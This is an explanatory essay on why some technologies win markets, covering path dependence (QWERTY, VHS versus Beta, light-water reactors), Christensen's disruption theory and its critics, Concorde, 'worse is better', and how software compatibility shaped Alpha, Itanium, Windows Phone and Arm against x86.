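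Kay's evidence applies to machines with typebars that could jam. The Hammond and Blickensderfer had no typebars, so their buyers could have used the Ideal keyboard without jamming. Once engineers had dealt with jamming on other machines too, people were typing on a layout that solved a problem they no longer had, as David said in 1985.

### How VHS overtook Beta

Sony began selling its Betamax recorder in Japan in May 1975. JVC, a smaller Japanese company, followed with VHS in October 1976. Both formats descended from the U-Matic, an earlier Sony recorder that had sold mainly to schools and other institutions, but neither could play the other's tapes. Cusumano, Mylonadis and Rosenbloom (1992), in *Strategic Maneuvering and Mass-Market Dynamics*, put together the production figures:

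| Year | Beta machines | VHS machines | Beta's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | 175,000 | 110,000 | 61% |
| 1977 | 424,000 | 339,000 | 56% |
| 1978 | 594,000 | 878,000 | 40% |
| 1980 | 1,489,000 | 2,922,000 | 34% |
| 1982 | 3,717,000 | 9,417,000 | 28% |
| 1984 | 6,042,000 | 23,464,000 | 20% |
| 1986 | 1,106,000 | 29,553,000 | 4% |

Beta accounted for 58 percent of video recorders made from 1975 to 1977. It fell behind in 1978, and by 1984 VHS was outselling it by four to one. Beta's sales still rose every year until 1984 because the market was growing fast.

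Beta's early lead makes VHS's win an awkward example of lock-in. Sony sold its machine first, had the larger share for three years and had a better reputation in video than JVC. If small early leads usually grew into monopolies, Beta should have won.

Recording time was Beta's most obvious weakness. The first Betamax tapes lasted one hour, too short for most films, while VHS tapes lasted two. In 1974 the American electronics company RCA lent 200 of its experimental recorders to customers and decided that two hours was the minimum. When Sony showed RCA the Betamax that September, RCA was impressed enough to abandon its own recorder, but it refused to sell Sony's. Matsushita, JVC's much larger parent company, also objected to the one-hour limit.

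Sony had a two-hour machine on sale by March 1977, five months after JVC. But in February RCA had asked Matsushita for a machine that could record a football game, which meant at least three hours. Matsushita put 70 engineers on the problem, and in two months they doubled the recording time to four hours by running the tape more slowly and making each recorded track half as wide. JVC's staff objected that this sacrificed picture quality, but RCA still ordered about 50,000 machines for that year. Sony didn't offer more than four hours until March 1979.

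The request shows why the choice of measure matters. On a given length of tape, engineers could trade picture quality for recording time. Someone who wanted to record a complete football game while out had good reason to accept a slightly worse picture.

### Why other companies chose VHS

Sony and JVC also treated potential partners differently. Sony regretted compromising with other companies over the U-Matic, so it began preparing its factories for the Betamax before it asked anyone to join. When Hitachi asked for a licence in July 1975, Sony refused because it was still improving the machine. It also would not build recorders for other companies to sell under their own names. Its chairman, Akio Morita, said in 1976 that "Sony is not an OEM manufacturer," using the industry's term for a company that does this.

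JVC was too small to win alone, so it signed up Hitachi, Sharp and Mitsubishi, supplied them with finished machines until they could make their own, and let them help improve the format. It then did the same in Europe, where companies such as Telefunken, Thomson and Thorn needed something better than the ageing Philips recorder. By 1984, 40 companies were selling VHS machines, compared with 12 selling Beta. Morita later admitted that Sony should have worked harder to build a family of companies around its format.

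In 1978 Matsushita could make 100,000 recorders a month, more than all the other Japanese manufacturers combined, and the VHS companies, including Matsushita, had about two-thirds of the country's capacity. JVC had designed its VHS machine with fewer parts, which made it easier to build. In 1977 the American company Zenith was paying Sony $100 more for each Beta machine than RCA was paying Matsushita for VHS. RCA used the difference to cut its retail price that August, and Sony and Zenith took more than two months to match it.

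VHS took the lead before films mattered much. In the late 1970s three-quarters of American owners of video recorders had bought no recorded tapes, and most used their machines to record television. But that lead, and RCA's practice of giving away two films with each recorder, encouraged distributors to favour VHS. One estimate put VHS at 70 to 90 percent of American cassette dealers' revenue by 1980. Tape sales and rentals then doubled every year from 1982 to 1986, and because shops had more to offer VHS owners, more buyers chose VHS. Cusumano and colleagues thought that without this growth VHS would probably still have won, but Beta might have survived as a minority format.

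They also compared the models that the main manufacturers introduced over ten years, and found that neither format had more than a brief advantage in features, price or picture quality. Sony was usually first with a new feature, such as wireless remote control or high-fidelity sound, but Matsushita or JVC often caught up within months. VHS pictures were no better than Beta's and may have been worse, but any difference was too small for Sony to build a separate market on.

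Quality did matter when the differences were large. In 1974, companies were developing six incompatible home video recorders. The four with serious flaws all failed, including one of Matsushita's own.

### Why most nuclear reactors use ordinary water

A reactor needs a coolant to carry away its heat. Most designs also need a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down so that they split more uranium atoms. A light-water reactor uses ordinary water for both. Its main early rivals used either heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, or a gas coolant, usually with a graphite moderator.

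In the first years of civilian nuclear power, gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water*. Today the pressurised-water reactor, one of the two main kinds of light-water reactor, leads in both existing capacity and new construction.

Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, argued that many experts consider light water reactors inferior to other designs, and that light water won largely because the US Navy adopted it early and developed it heavily for submarines. Light water reactors are compact, which a submarine needs but a power station on land does not. By the time utilities wanted reactors, engineers knew far more about light water than about any other design. Engineers then learned more from each new plant, which is the feedback from experience that Arthur had in mind.

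Government support and cheap early sales extended the head start. The US Department of Energy's *Nuclear Industry Innovation Pathway Study* (2017) describes how the Atomic Energy Commission, the federal agency then in charge of nuclear power, ran a demonstration programme that brought together reactor designers, manufacturers and utilities. Demand for electricity was growing quickly, so utilities needed large new plants. From 1963 the two main American manufacturers, General Electric and Westinghouse, offered complete light-water plants at a fixed price and covered any cost overruns themselves. This removed much of the risk for the first buyers and won both companies their first full-scale commercial orders.

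The light-water reactor's rivals had technical advantages. Ordinary water absorbs some of the neutrons that keep the reaction going, so a light-water reactor needs enriched uranium, which is expensive to produce. Heavy water absorbs far fewer, so a reactor that uses it can run on natural uranium, and Canada's heavy-water design can refuel without shutting down. Gas-cooled reactors can run at higher temperatures and so turn more of their heat into electricity.

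But these are single measures of technical performance, and a utility cares about the cost of reliable electricity. Heavy water is expensive to make. Gas carries heat less effectively than water, so a gas-cooled reactor has to be larger for the same output and costs more to build. Both rivals also had serious backing outside the United States. France built gas-cooled reactors, then changed to light water around 1970. Britain persisted with a second generation of gas-cooled reactors and suffered long delays. Canada stayed with heavy water and succeeded, so light water's lead did not force every country to adopt it.

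France's change of mind can support either side. Light water may have been inherently cheaper, or American spending may have already made it cheaper by the time France compared the two designs. Nobody developed both with similar amounts of money and experience, so the question is as open as the one about steam cars.

### Were the outcomes mistakes?

The keyboard is a good example of path dependence but a poor example of a market choosing badly. Several layouts were available in the 1880s, and typists' habits preserved QWERTY after its mechanical purpose had gone. However, nobody has shown that the alternatives on sale at the time were better. Dvorak's layout is probably a little faster, by perhaps 5 percent for an expert, so settling early may have made typing permanently a little slower. Most trained typists are still right not to switch. David wrote in 1999 that cases like the keyboard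 were useful for explaining path dependence rather than typical of how technologies develop, and it is reasonable to use the keyboard that way.

VHS was not the worse product for most buyers. It recorded for longer while it was taking the lead, it came from more companies, and it was often cheaper. People who cared most about picture quality may have had reason to prefer Beta, and manufacturers had shipped about 26 million Beta machines by 1988. Beta buyers suffered when films in their format disappeared from the shops. The contest between incompatible formats caused that harm, and VHS buyers would have faced something similar if VHS had lost.

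The reactor is the most plausible case of a worse technology winning, and the hardest to prove. It meets one of David's conditions almost perfectly, since the Navy chose light water for reasons that had little to do with cheap electricity on land. Nobody knows whether another design would have produced that electricity more cheaply. If one would have, governments bear much of the responsibility, because they paid for the early development and so left utilities to choose between one mature technology and several unfinished ones.

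## When do price and ease of use matter more than performance?

VHS buyers accepted a picture that may have been slightly worse so that they could record a whole football game. Clayton Christensen, a professor at Harvard Business School, built a general theory of such trades, now known as disruptive innovation. Products often improve faster than people's needs grow, so many buyers end up with more performance than they can use. A product that is merely good enough can then win them over on size, convenience or price. Christensen developed the idea from the history of computer disk drives in *The Rigid Disk Drive Industry* (1993) and popularized it in the book *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997).

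### How a cheaper product catches up

Suppose an established product does exactly what its buyers need, and a cheaper one does only a quarter as much. Both improve by 50 percent a year, while needs grow by 25 percent. Each year the cheaper product gains on the buyers' needs by a factor of 1.5/1.25, or 1.2. At that rate it takes 7.6 years to make up a fourfold gap. The general formula is

*t = log(N/P) / log((1 + g)/(1 + n))*

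where *N* is what buyers need at the start, *P* is what the cheaper product offers, and *g* and *n* are the yearly growth rates of performance and need.

After 7.6 years, the established product is still four times as good as the cheaper one. But it now offers four times what its buyers need, so they gain nothing from the extra performance. In the net value formula, the benefit for the job is now the same for both products, and the other terms determine which has the higher net value.

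Christensen adopted a sequence from the consulting firm Windermere Associates in which buyers first compare what products can do, then their reliability, then their convenience. In this sequence, buyers choose on price only when several products satisfy them on all three.

In Christensen's account, the maker of the established product could sell the cheaper one too but usually doesn't, for reasons that look sensible at the time. Its best customers ask for more performance and pay well for it, while the cheaper product brings in less profit, from a small market of unfamiliar customers. Managers therefore put their engineers to work on the established product, and newcomers get several years to improve the cheaper one.

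### Disk drives from mainframes to laptops

In the mid-1970s the disk drives in mainframes, the large computers that companies and governments used, had disks 14 inches across. Over the next decade new firms introduced three smaller sizes. Each size at first held far less data than the customers for the previous size wanted:

| Disk size | On sale from | Early capacity | First main buyers | What buyers of larger drives wanted |
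|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 inches | 1978–80 | 10–40 megabytes | Minicomputer makers | 300–400 megabytes (mainframe makers) |
| 5.25 inches | 1980 | 5–10 megabytes | Desktop computer makers | 40–60 megabytes (minicomputer makers) |
| 3.5 inches | 1984 | About 20 megabytes | Portable computer makers | 40–60 megabytes (desktop makers) |

Christensen's book compares typical drives of 1981:

| | 8-inch drive | 5.25-inch drive |
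|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 60 megabytes | 10 megabytes |
| Time to find data | 30 milliseconds | 160 milliseconds |
| Weight | 21 pounds | 6 pounds |
| Price | $3,000 | $2,000 |
| Price per megabyte | $50 | $200 |

The smaller drive was slower and cost four times as much per megabyte. But a company building a desktop computer didn't need the larger drive's 60 megabytes. It needed a drive that fit in the case, and the smaller one cost $1,000 less.

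In the 1980s the capacity of 5.25-inch drives grew by about 50 percent a year, while the capacity that desktop buyers wanted grew by about 25 percent. The small drives soon held enough data for minicomputers, and minicomputer makers began to buy them for their size and price.

Most of the leading firms in each generation of disk drives lost their position in the next. Two-thirds of the companies that made 14-inch drives never introduced an 8-inch model, and the others were about two years late. Eventually every independent maker of 14-inch drives left the industry. The leading makers of 8-inch drives were Shugart Associates, Micropolis, Priam and Quantum, and only Micropolis became a significant maker of 5.25-inch drives.

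Seagate, which had introduced the 5.25-inch drive, had working 3.5-inch prototypes by 1985. Its managers shelved the project after showing the prototypes to customers such as IBM, which wanted more capacity for its next desktop machines. Conner Peripherals, founded by people who had left Seagate and another drive maker, began shipping 3.5-inch drives in 1987 and sold them to Compaq. Seagate followed in 1988 but sold almost none of its small drives to makers of portable computers.

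The later move to 2.5-inch drives went differently. The newcomer Prairietek introduced one in 1989, but Conner took 95 percent of the market within about two years. Conner's existing customers built portable computers and wanted smaller drives, so it had a strong reason to make them. This supports Christensen's view that the earlier leaders had the engineering skill to make smaller drives but failed because of what their customers asked for.

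Failure was common throughout the disk drive industry. Seventeen firms made disk drives in 1976, and by 1995 all of them except IBM's operation had failed or been bought. Of the 129 firms that entered during that time, 109 also failed. A long list of failed leaders is therefore weak evidence for any particular explanation of why they failed.

### What critics found in Christensen's cases

The historian Jill Lepore attacked Christensen's theory of disruption in a New Yorker essay, *The Disruption Machine* (2014). According to Slate (2014), the most substantive part was her rereading of his cases. Seagate, supposedly a typical victim of disruption, remained a leader in disk drives. It bought Conner in 1996 and was the industry's largest company when Christensen's book came out the next year. Lepore also found facts that didn't fit his accounts of steel, mechanical excavators and department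 stores.

Seagate's later success is good evidence that market leaders can ignore a cheap rival and survive. It is weaker evidence against Christensen's history of disk drives. His book reports that Seagate missed the portable market and then used 3.5-inch drives to defend its desktop business, which is compatible with that success.

Lepore also accused the theory's supporters of circular reasoning. When an established company fails, Lepore wrote, they blame its failure to disrupt, and when it succeeds, they say it hasn't failed yet. Christensen's changing account of the iPhone gives this charge some support. In *The Theory of Disruptive Innovation*, Andrew King (2017) describes how Christensen used the theory to disparage the iPhone's prospects, then later called it disruptive to personal computers rather than to other phones.

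Christensen responded angrily to Lepore but agreed that people had overused the theory. In an interview with Harvard Business Review, he complained that they twisted the idea and "use it to justify whatever they wanted to do in the first place". Michael Raynor, who wrote a second book with Christensen, argued in Deloitte's *Of waves and ripples* that the theory had matured because people constantly questioned it and tested its limits.

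The thesis *The innovator's dilemma?* re-examined the disk drive industry from 1986 to 1988, using Christensen's data source, and concluded that the data did not support his model. Christensen blamed such results on oversimplified versions of his theory and maintained that a proper test had to compare the theory with many historical cases.

King and Baljir Baatartogtokh (2015), in *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?*, took up that suggestion. They collected all 77 examples from Christensen's first two books and questioned 79 people who knew the industries, most of them academics. Each expert judged whether a case had the four elements of the theory. Digitopoly's *Disrupting the Theory of Disruption* (2015) gives exact counts for two of the elements, and King gives approximate shares for the others:

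| Element | Cases that had it |
|---|---|
| Market leaders were steadily improving their products | 53 of 77 |
| The improvements went beyond what customers needed | 17 of 77 |
| Leaders were able to respond but failed to | Just over 60% |
| Leaders lost substantial market share as a result | Just over 60% |
| All four | 7 of 77 |

Christensen chose the cases to illustrate his theory, so a sample of other industries would probably fit it even less well. But a case had to pass four tests to count as a fit, and experts may disagree about what customers needed decades ago. Juan Pablo Vázquez Sampere and Martin Bienenstock disputed the conclusions in MIT Sloan Management Review (2016).

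Market leaders gave customers more performance than they needed in only 17 cases but lost ground in roughly 47, so in at least 30 cases they lost ground without exceeding what customers needed. A cheaper or more convenient product can evidently win while people still want something better. They may not want it enough to pay for it, or the leader may have lost for some other reason. Post offices, for example, had no good way to respond to email.

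King and Baatartogtokh recommended using the best parts of the theory alongside ordinary strategic analysis, including a calculation of what winning would be worth. King's example is Kodak, which Christensen advised on digital photography. For a time Kodak was the largest maker of digital cameras in North America, with 28 percent of the market, but cameras had narrow margins and their owners no longer bought film. Kodak went bankrupt. Its rival Fujifilm used its knowledge of film chemistry to make coatings for flat-panel displays and other products. It survived as a $21 billion business, with only about 5 percent of that from digital cameras.

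### Concorde and the cost of speed

Engineers disagreed about keyboards and reactors, but Concorde was plainly much faster than the airliners it competed with. The Anglo-French aircraft began commercial flights in 1976 and, according to British Airways, cruised at 1,350 miles an hour with seats for 100 passengers. Its competitors were wide-body jets, which have two aisles and carry several hundred people. PBS's *Supersonic Dream* gives the figures needed to compare them on the 5,547-kilometre route from London to New York:

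| | Concorde | Boeing 747-100 | DC-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed (km per hour) | 2,160 | 826 | 829 |
| People aboard, with crew | 109 | 423 | 283 |
| Fuel per hour (US gallons) | 6,771 | 3,638 | 3,130 |
| Fuel for the crossing (US gallons) | 17,400 | 24,400 | 20,900 |
| Fuel per person (US gallons) | 160 | 58 | 74 |

Concorde used less fuel than a 747 on the crossing because the flight took much less time. But the 747 carried almost four times as many people, so Concorde used nearly three times as much fuel per passenger. Concorde also had fewer passengers to share the cost of pilots and maintenance.

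Concorde's makers initially expected to sell 350, according to The Independent, but only British Airways and Air France bought it. The factories built 20, of which 14 entered service, seven with each airline. Boeing eventually built 1,574 of its slower 747s. Boeing had also overestimated the demand for speed. It designed the 747 to be easy to use as a freighter because it expected supersonic aircraft to take over long passenger routes.

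According to Hodder Education, the oil crisis of 1973–74 ended the era of cheap oil just before Concorde entered service, and the United States and other countries banned supersonic flight over land because of the noise. These bans, and a range of 4,143 miles that was too short for a non-stop flight across the Pacific, left Concorde few routes on which it could use its speed.

Some passengers found Concorde's speed worth paying for. Travel Weekly listed a return fare from London to New York of £6,290 before tax. If an ordinary seat cost £500 and Concorde saved seven hours over the round trip, a passenger would have had to value an hour at more than £800 to choose it on time alone. Travel Weekly's description of the passengers fits this. About 80 percent were men, and 43 percent of those men were managing directors or senior managers. British Airways reported operating profits from Concorde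 in later years, but it never had to recover the development cost, which the British and French governments paid. The programme had cost £1.3 billion by 1976, according to Key.Aero's *Fifty facts about Concorde*.

### Does ease of use predict what people use?

Products take effort to use as well as money to buy. Fred Davis, an information systems researcher, tested how much that effort matters for office software in *Perceived Usefulness, Perceived Ease of Use, and User Acceptance of Information Technology* (1989). He defined perceived usefulness as the degree to which people believe a program would improve their performance at work, and perceived ease of use as the degree to which they believe using it would be free of effort. Davis's "usefulness" is narrower than usefulness as defined earlier because it leaves out price and effort.

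In the first study, 112 people at an IBM laboratory in Toronto rated an email system called PROFS and a file editor called XEDIT, and reported how much they used each. In the second, 40 business students in Boston tried two graphics programs, Chart-Master and Pendraw, and predicted how much they would use them. Davis then calculated how closely the ratings went with use, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one:

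| | Reported current use (first study) | Predicted future use (second study) |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived usefulness | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| Perceived ease of use | 0.45 | 0.59 |

Perceived usefulness predicted use better than perceived ease of use did in both studies. Based on the squared correlations, usefulness ratings can account for 40 percent of the variation in use in the first study and 72 percent in the second, compared with 20 and 35 percent for ease-of-use ratings.

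Ease of use may still matter more than these figures suggest. In Davis's statistical analysis, it had little additional effect once usefulness was taken into account. It may therefore work mainly through usefulness, because people get less done with a program they find hard to operate and so judge it less useful. People will put up with a difficult program if it does something they need, but ease of use won't persuade them to adopt one that doesn't help them. Ease of use therefore counts most when several programs can do the job, which agrees with the sequence Christensen adopted.

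Neither study measured actual use. People who had just called a program useful may have wanted to sound consistent when they said how much they used it, and the students were only guessing about their future use. Adams, Nelson and Todd (1992), in *Perceived Usefulness, Ease of Use, and Usage of Information Technology*, repeated the work with other users and programs and tested whether the questionnaires were sound. *Empirical Evaluation of the Revised Technology Acceptance Model* (1996) recorded people's actual use of an email system. Users' beliefs about the system still helped to predict what they intended to do, but their own reports of use differed from the records.

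### "Worse is better"

Programmers have their own version of the argument that good-enough technology wins. Richard Gabriel ran a company that sold tools for Lisp, a programming language popular in artificial intelligence research. By 1989 the company was struggling, while the Unix operating system and the C programming language, which Gabriel's colleagues thought inferior, were spreading widely. Gabriel tried to explain why in *The Rise of Worse is Better*.

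Gabriel contrasted two traditions of software design. Designers in the first, which Gabriel associated with MIT, want a program to be correct, consistent and complete, and care more about making it simple to use than simple to build. Designers in the second, named after New Jersey, where Unix originated, care most about making the program simple to build and will sacrifice some of the other qualities for that.

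Gabriel's example is a program that is interrupted while the operating system is carrying out a long task for it. The MIT system backed out of the task and returned the program to the instruction that had requested it, so the program automatically repeated the request when it resumed. Unix sometimes just reported that the task had failed, and each programmer had to write code to check for this and try again. That made more work for programmers, but the operating system was much simpler to write.

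Simple software is also easy to move to new machines, and it runs well on small, slow ones. Gabriel estimated that early Unix and C provided 50 to 80 percent of what people wanted. This was enough for them to spread, and their users then had a reason to improve them. Gabriel wrote that by 1987 the compilers that translate Lisp into machine code were about as good as those for C, but many more experts wanted to improve the C compilers. This is the feedback in Arthur's model, with simplicity providing the early lead. Gabriel added that the first version must be "basically good", so his argument doesn't favour bad software.

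Gabriel soon attacked the idea under the pseudonym "Nickieben Bourbaki". *Worse is Better is Worse*, written in the winter of 1991–92, pointed out that Unix had never competed directly with the systems Gabriel admired. Those ran on the expensive PDP-10. Unix ran on the much cheaper PDP-11, where the main alternative was "vastly worse", and later on the Vax, which still cost only a fifth as much as a PDP-10. By this account, Unix spread because people bought cheap computers and it was the best system for those machines. Gabriel, as Bourbaki, also called it corrosive to teach young designers to aim for less than the best.

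Gabriel never settled whether "worse is better". For a conference panel in 2000, he wrote one paper against the idea and, a month later, another in favour of it. Bourbaki's history explains more convincingly how Unix spread. A laboratory that could afford only a PDP-11 lost nothing by choosing Unix, because it could not have run the better systems anyway.

### When buyers keep paying for more

The better product is worth buying when its extra benefit exceeds its extra price and effort. For some jobs, the benefit of better performance soon stops growing. A spreadsheet that recalculates in a tenth of a second is already fast enough for almost everyone. For other jobs, that limit is still far off. The experts King and Baatartogtokh consulted thought that improvements in surgery and air travel had never exceeded what mainstream customers wanted, and patients gain from every reduction in the risk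 of an operation.

Improvements in performance can also increase what customers need. A ten-megabyte hard drive was plenty for a desktop computer in 1981, but it would hold only two or three songs in a common digital format. As drives got bigger, people found new things to store, so a drive that was good enough one year was too small a few years later.

Convenience may be another quality that buyers rarely have too much of. Ben Thompson defended Christensen against Lepore in *Critiquing Disruption Theory*, published in his business newsletter Stratechery, but had argued in 2013 that the theory works less well for consumer products. A company's purchasing department compares specifications and prices, while people who buy their own phones notice every day how pleasant they are to use, and many will pay more for that even when a cheaper phone can do the same things. This would explain how the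 iPhone succeeded despite its high price.

The choice also depends largely on how often the buyer will use the product and what the buyer's time is worth. Suppose one design program costs $2,000 a year and another costs $100, and the expensive one saves ten minutes per use. An engineer who uses it on 250 days a year saves almost 42 hours. If the engineer's time costs $100 an hour, that is worth about $4,200, well above the $1,900 difference in price. A hobbyist who uses it once a week and values an hour at $20 saves only about $170, and should buy the cheap program. If there are ten hobbyists for every engineer, the cheap program will have ten times as many users but half the revenue.

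## How do compatibility and complementary products decide the outcome?

An engineer whose design program runs on only one kind of computer can't use a faster computer of another kind for that work. Established products therefore have an advantage that doesn't depend on their own performance. Programs attract users and users attract programmers, just as VHS owners attracted film distributors and the films attracted more VHS owners. A new product has to attract both users and the companies that supply programs or films at the same time.

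A hypothetical phone shows how hard it is to attract both users and app developers to a new product. One owner in a hundred will buy a given app, and the developer keeps $2 from each sale, so a million owners bring in $20,000. An app that costs $100,000 to adapt for the phone needs five million owners to break even. But people won't buy the phone until it has the apps they use. If the apps that cost less than $20,000 to adapt attract only a million owners, the phone stays at that number. If it started with ten million, apps costing up to $200,000 to adapt would pay for themselves, and those might attract enough people to keep it growing.

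A newcomer can try to escape by paying developers, or by running programs written for its rival. Companies have tried both.

### Alpha against the Pentium Pro

Every processor has an instruction set, the list of basic commands it can carry out, such as adding two numbers. A compiler translates a program into those commands, and the translated program won't run on a processor with a different set. Intel's instruction set, x86, dates from 1978 and became the standard for personal computers after IBM chose an Intel chip for its PC. By the early 1990s many engineers thought x86 was needlessly complicated. They preferred RISC (reduced instruction set computer) designs, whose simpler, more uniform commands made it easier for a chip to carry out several at once.

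Digital Equipment Corporation introduced a RISC processor called Alpha in 1992, and for three years it was the fastest in the industry on everyday software. In January 1995, MicroDesign Resources (1995) projected that, if growth rates held, the fastest RISC chip in 2000 would score 3,000 on a standard speed test and the fastest x86 chip only 1,200.

Before the end of the year, Intel's Pentium Pro had narrowly overtaken Alpha. The table gives scores on SPEC95, a set of test programs. The integer score covers tasks like compressing files, and the floating-point score covers scientific calculations.

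| | 300-MHz Alpha | 200-MHz Pentium Pro | 500-MHz Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| On sale from | Spring 1995 | Late 1995 | Autumn 1996 |
| Integer score | 7.75 | 8.09 | 12.6 |
| Floating-point score | 12.4 | 5.99 | 18 (estimate) |
| Price in July 1996 | $695 | $707 | Over $2,000 (expected) |

The scores for the two 1995 chips come from Microprocessor Report's *Chart Watch* (1996), and the other figures come from the newsletter's analyst Linley Gwennap. The 500-MHz Alpha was again roughly 50% faster than the Pentium Pro on integer programs and more than twice as fast on scientific ones. The prices understate the cost of Alpha's speed. The Pentium Pro came with its own cache, a small, fast memory, while Alpha needed four megabytes of expensive extra cache chips to perform at its best (Gwennap 1996).

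Few people bought Digital's Alpha chips. In *RISC Ambushed by Pentium Pro*, Gwennap (1996) called Alpha "essentially an in-house architecture" because hardly any company except Digital built computers around it. A year later, Gwennap (1997) reported that Alpha had regained the lead in speed but had still not gained a large market share. Mitsubishi, which had agreed to make Alpha chips, had gone another year with almost no revenue from them.

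Alpha's main obstacle was software. It could run Windows NT, Microsoft's operating system for business users, but most Windows programs existed only in x86 form. Digital offered a program called FX!32 to translate them, and by some measurements the translated programs ran at 70 percent of the speed of programs written for Alpha. At that rate, the fastest Alpha's 12.6 falls to 8.8, so someone who depended on old programs would have got little more speed from it than from a Pentium Pro. Most buyers of Windows NT spent $4,000 or less on a computer, and few Alpha machines cost that little. A physicist who compiled every program from scratch therefore had good reason to buy an Alpha, but an office that relied on existing Windows software did not.

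### How Intel kept up

Intel also sold far more chips, so each new design cost it less per chip. In a hypothetical case where a design and its manufacturing equipment cost $1 billion, a company that sells 50 million chips has to recover $20 on each, while one that sells 2.5 million has to recover $400. Intel could therefore cut prices and still invest in better factories.

Those factories explain much of the race. Smaller features allow faster chips, and when the Pentium Pro took the lead, Intel was making chips with features 0.35 microns across while Digital was still at 0.5. Gwennap thought the Pentium Pro won because of this manufacturing advantage, despite an instruction set that held it back. When Digital reached 0.35 microns, Alpha's performance rose by 70 percent within a year, mostly because of the new process. The Pentium Pro's performance against Alpha in December 1995 therefore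 partly reflected Intel's manufacturing lead, which weakens it as evidence that x86 had caught up with RISC.

Intel had also adopted its rivals' methods. According to the web page *x86 CPU Jihad*, the Pentium Pro translated x86 commands into RISC-like ones inside the chip. The chip could hold 40 of these and start whichever were ready, whereas the Alpha of 1995 ran most of its commands in their original order. The translation took up space on the chip, but it was invisible to customers, who got much of the speed of RISC and kept all their programs.

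This made it hard for any RISC company to offer enough extra speed to justify switching. The computer maker Data General had to pay for a switch anyway, because its processor family was being discontinued. It considered the RISC chips but chose the Pentium Pro.

PowerPC, a RISC family from IBM, Motorola and Apple, did better than Alpha. Sales of PowerPC computers grew from about 800,000 in 1994 to nearly 2.5 million in 1995, but almost all of them were Macintoshes, which had their own software library. IBM's PowerPC machines for other users were expensive at launch and had little software. By the end of 1996, support for Windows NT had ended on PowerPC and on MIPS, another RISC family, so Alpha was the only alternative to x86 for people who wanted to run NT.

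### Intel's own attempt to replace x86

Intel itself then tried to move its customers to a new instruction set with Itanium, a 64-bit processor it developed with Hewlett-Packard (HP). A 32-bit program can address only 2³² bytes of memory, about 4 gigabytes, and companies with large databases were starting to need more. Itanium also relied on the compiler, rather than the chip, to work out in advance which commands could run at the same time.

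Itanium failed despite very high expectations, even though in models of expectations a product can win because everyone believes it will. In 1997 the research firm IDC forecast Itanium sales of $38 billion for 2001, according to Klein's *Itanium (IA-64), an Obituary*. Compaq, which had bought Digital, gave up Alpha in favour of Itanium.

The first Itanium went on sale in May 2001, three years late. It could run x86 programs, but slowly. OSnews' *The Itanic Saga* reports that ordinary x86 chips beat it at most work. Incompatibility was probably not its only weakness. *A Critical Look at IA-64* (2000), by Martin Hopkins of IBM Research, had examined the published design and concluded that it was not the fundamental breakthrough its makers had promised.

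AMD, a much smaller company that also made x86 chips, added 64-bit instructions to the existing instruction set instead. Its Opteron processor, released in 2003, ran old programs at full speed, and owners could move to 64-bit versions one program at a time. AMD avoided the newcomer's problem because neither buyers nor software makers had to wait for the other to switch.

The Register (2004) reported in January that IDC had cut its forecast for Itanium sales in 2007 from $8.7 billion to $7.5 billion and expected growing pressure from chips like Opteron. InternetNews' *Wither Itanium?* describes how HP, which had helped design Itanium, announced that February that it would sell Opteron servers too. Intel added compatible 64-bit instructions to its own x86 chips the same year. In 2000 IDC had predicted that Itanium servers would bring in $28 billion in 2004, but they brought in $1.4 billion,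 according to Neowin's *Intel misses Itanium sales mark by $26.6bn*.

The x86 programs people already owned mattered more than Intel's money and support from manufacturers, and AMD's chips could run those programs as well as Intel's could.

### Paying for apps: Windows Phone

Microsoft benefited from the feedback between users and programmers on personal computers, but it was the newcomer on phones. Windows Phone came out in late 2010, after the iPhone and Google's Android. Reviewers liked its clear, simple design, and in 2013 Bloomberg Businessweek reported how closely Apple's new iPhone software resembled Windows Phone.

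In April 2012 Windows Phone had about 70,000 apps, compared with 400,000 for Android and 600,000 for Apple's devices, according to Scientific American's *Microsoft Reaches into Purse for Apps*. The total matters less than whether the apps a buyer relies on are available. If a buyer relies on ten apps, and each has a 90 percent chance of being available, the chance that all ten are available is 0.9¹⁰, or 35 percent. If each has a 99 percent chance, it is 90 percent. A few missing apps can therefore put off a large share of buyers, although this calculation treats the apps as independent, and in practice the most popular ones tend to arrive first, which improves the odds.

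To fill the gaps, Microsoft first offered developers free phones and prominent places in its app store, but many refused. Fortune's *How many iPhone app developers can Microsoft buy?* (2012) reported that Microsoft had begun paying part of the development cost, which ran from $60,000 to $600,000 per app. Under the invented assumptions above, a developer without this help would have needed 3 million to 30 million phone owners to break even. In 2013, TechRadar's *Want to earn a quick 100K?* relayed a report that Microsoft was offering some companies $100,000 or more.

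Microsoft also paid for quantity. CodeGuru's *Microsoft Fuels Windows app Development with Cold, Hard Cash* (2013) describes an offer of $100 for each of the first 10,000 apps that American developers published in Microsoft's stores for phones and computers. That would have cost at most $1 million, less than the cost of two of the most expensive apps. The offer made the total number of apps look better, but buyers are unlikely to be missing an app that someone will write for $100.

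In June 2013, Microsoft's *19 summer break limited time offer* (2013) advertised more than 160,000 apps and games for Windows Phone, over twice as many as 14 months earlier. But important apps still came late. The music service Pandora reached Windows Phone five years after its first mobile apps, with financial and technical help from Microsoft. ITPro Today's *Paying Developers to Support Windows 8 is a Slippery Slope* argued that such late arrivals pleased existing owners but also drew attention to how far behind the system was.

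Windows Phone's share of worldwide smartphone sales peaked at about 4 percent in 2013, and Microsoft gave up on it within a few years. The shortage of apps was probably not the only reason, since rival phones had a head start and were also pleasant to use. But Microsoft's payments to developers didn't start the feedback it needed, in which apps attract users who in turn attract more developers. A subsidy can persuade a developer to write the first version of an app, but the developer needs customers to keep it up to date.

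### How Arm got past x86

The same feedback should have protected x86 from Arm, a British company that licenses its processor designs to other firms. Arm's instruction set is a RISC design, and x86 programs won't run on Arm processors without translation.

Arm first won the market for phones. Phones have small batteries, so their designers cared about how much power a chip used. Nobody expected a phone to run desktop programs, so the x86 software library gave Intel almost no advantage there. When Intel later tried to sell x86 chips for phones, it lacked the apps. Nearly every smartphone now has an Arm processor, and phone makers sell more than a billion phones a year, several times the number of personal computers. This gave Arm's licensees the large production volumes that had once helped Intel beat Alpha.

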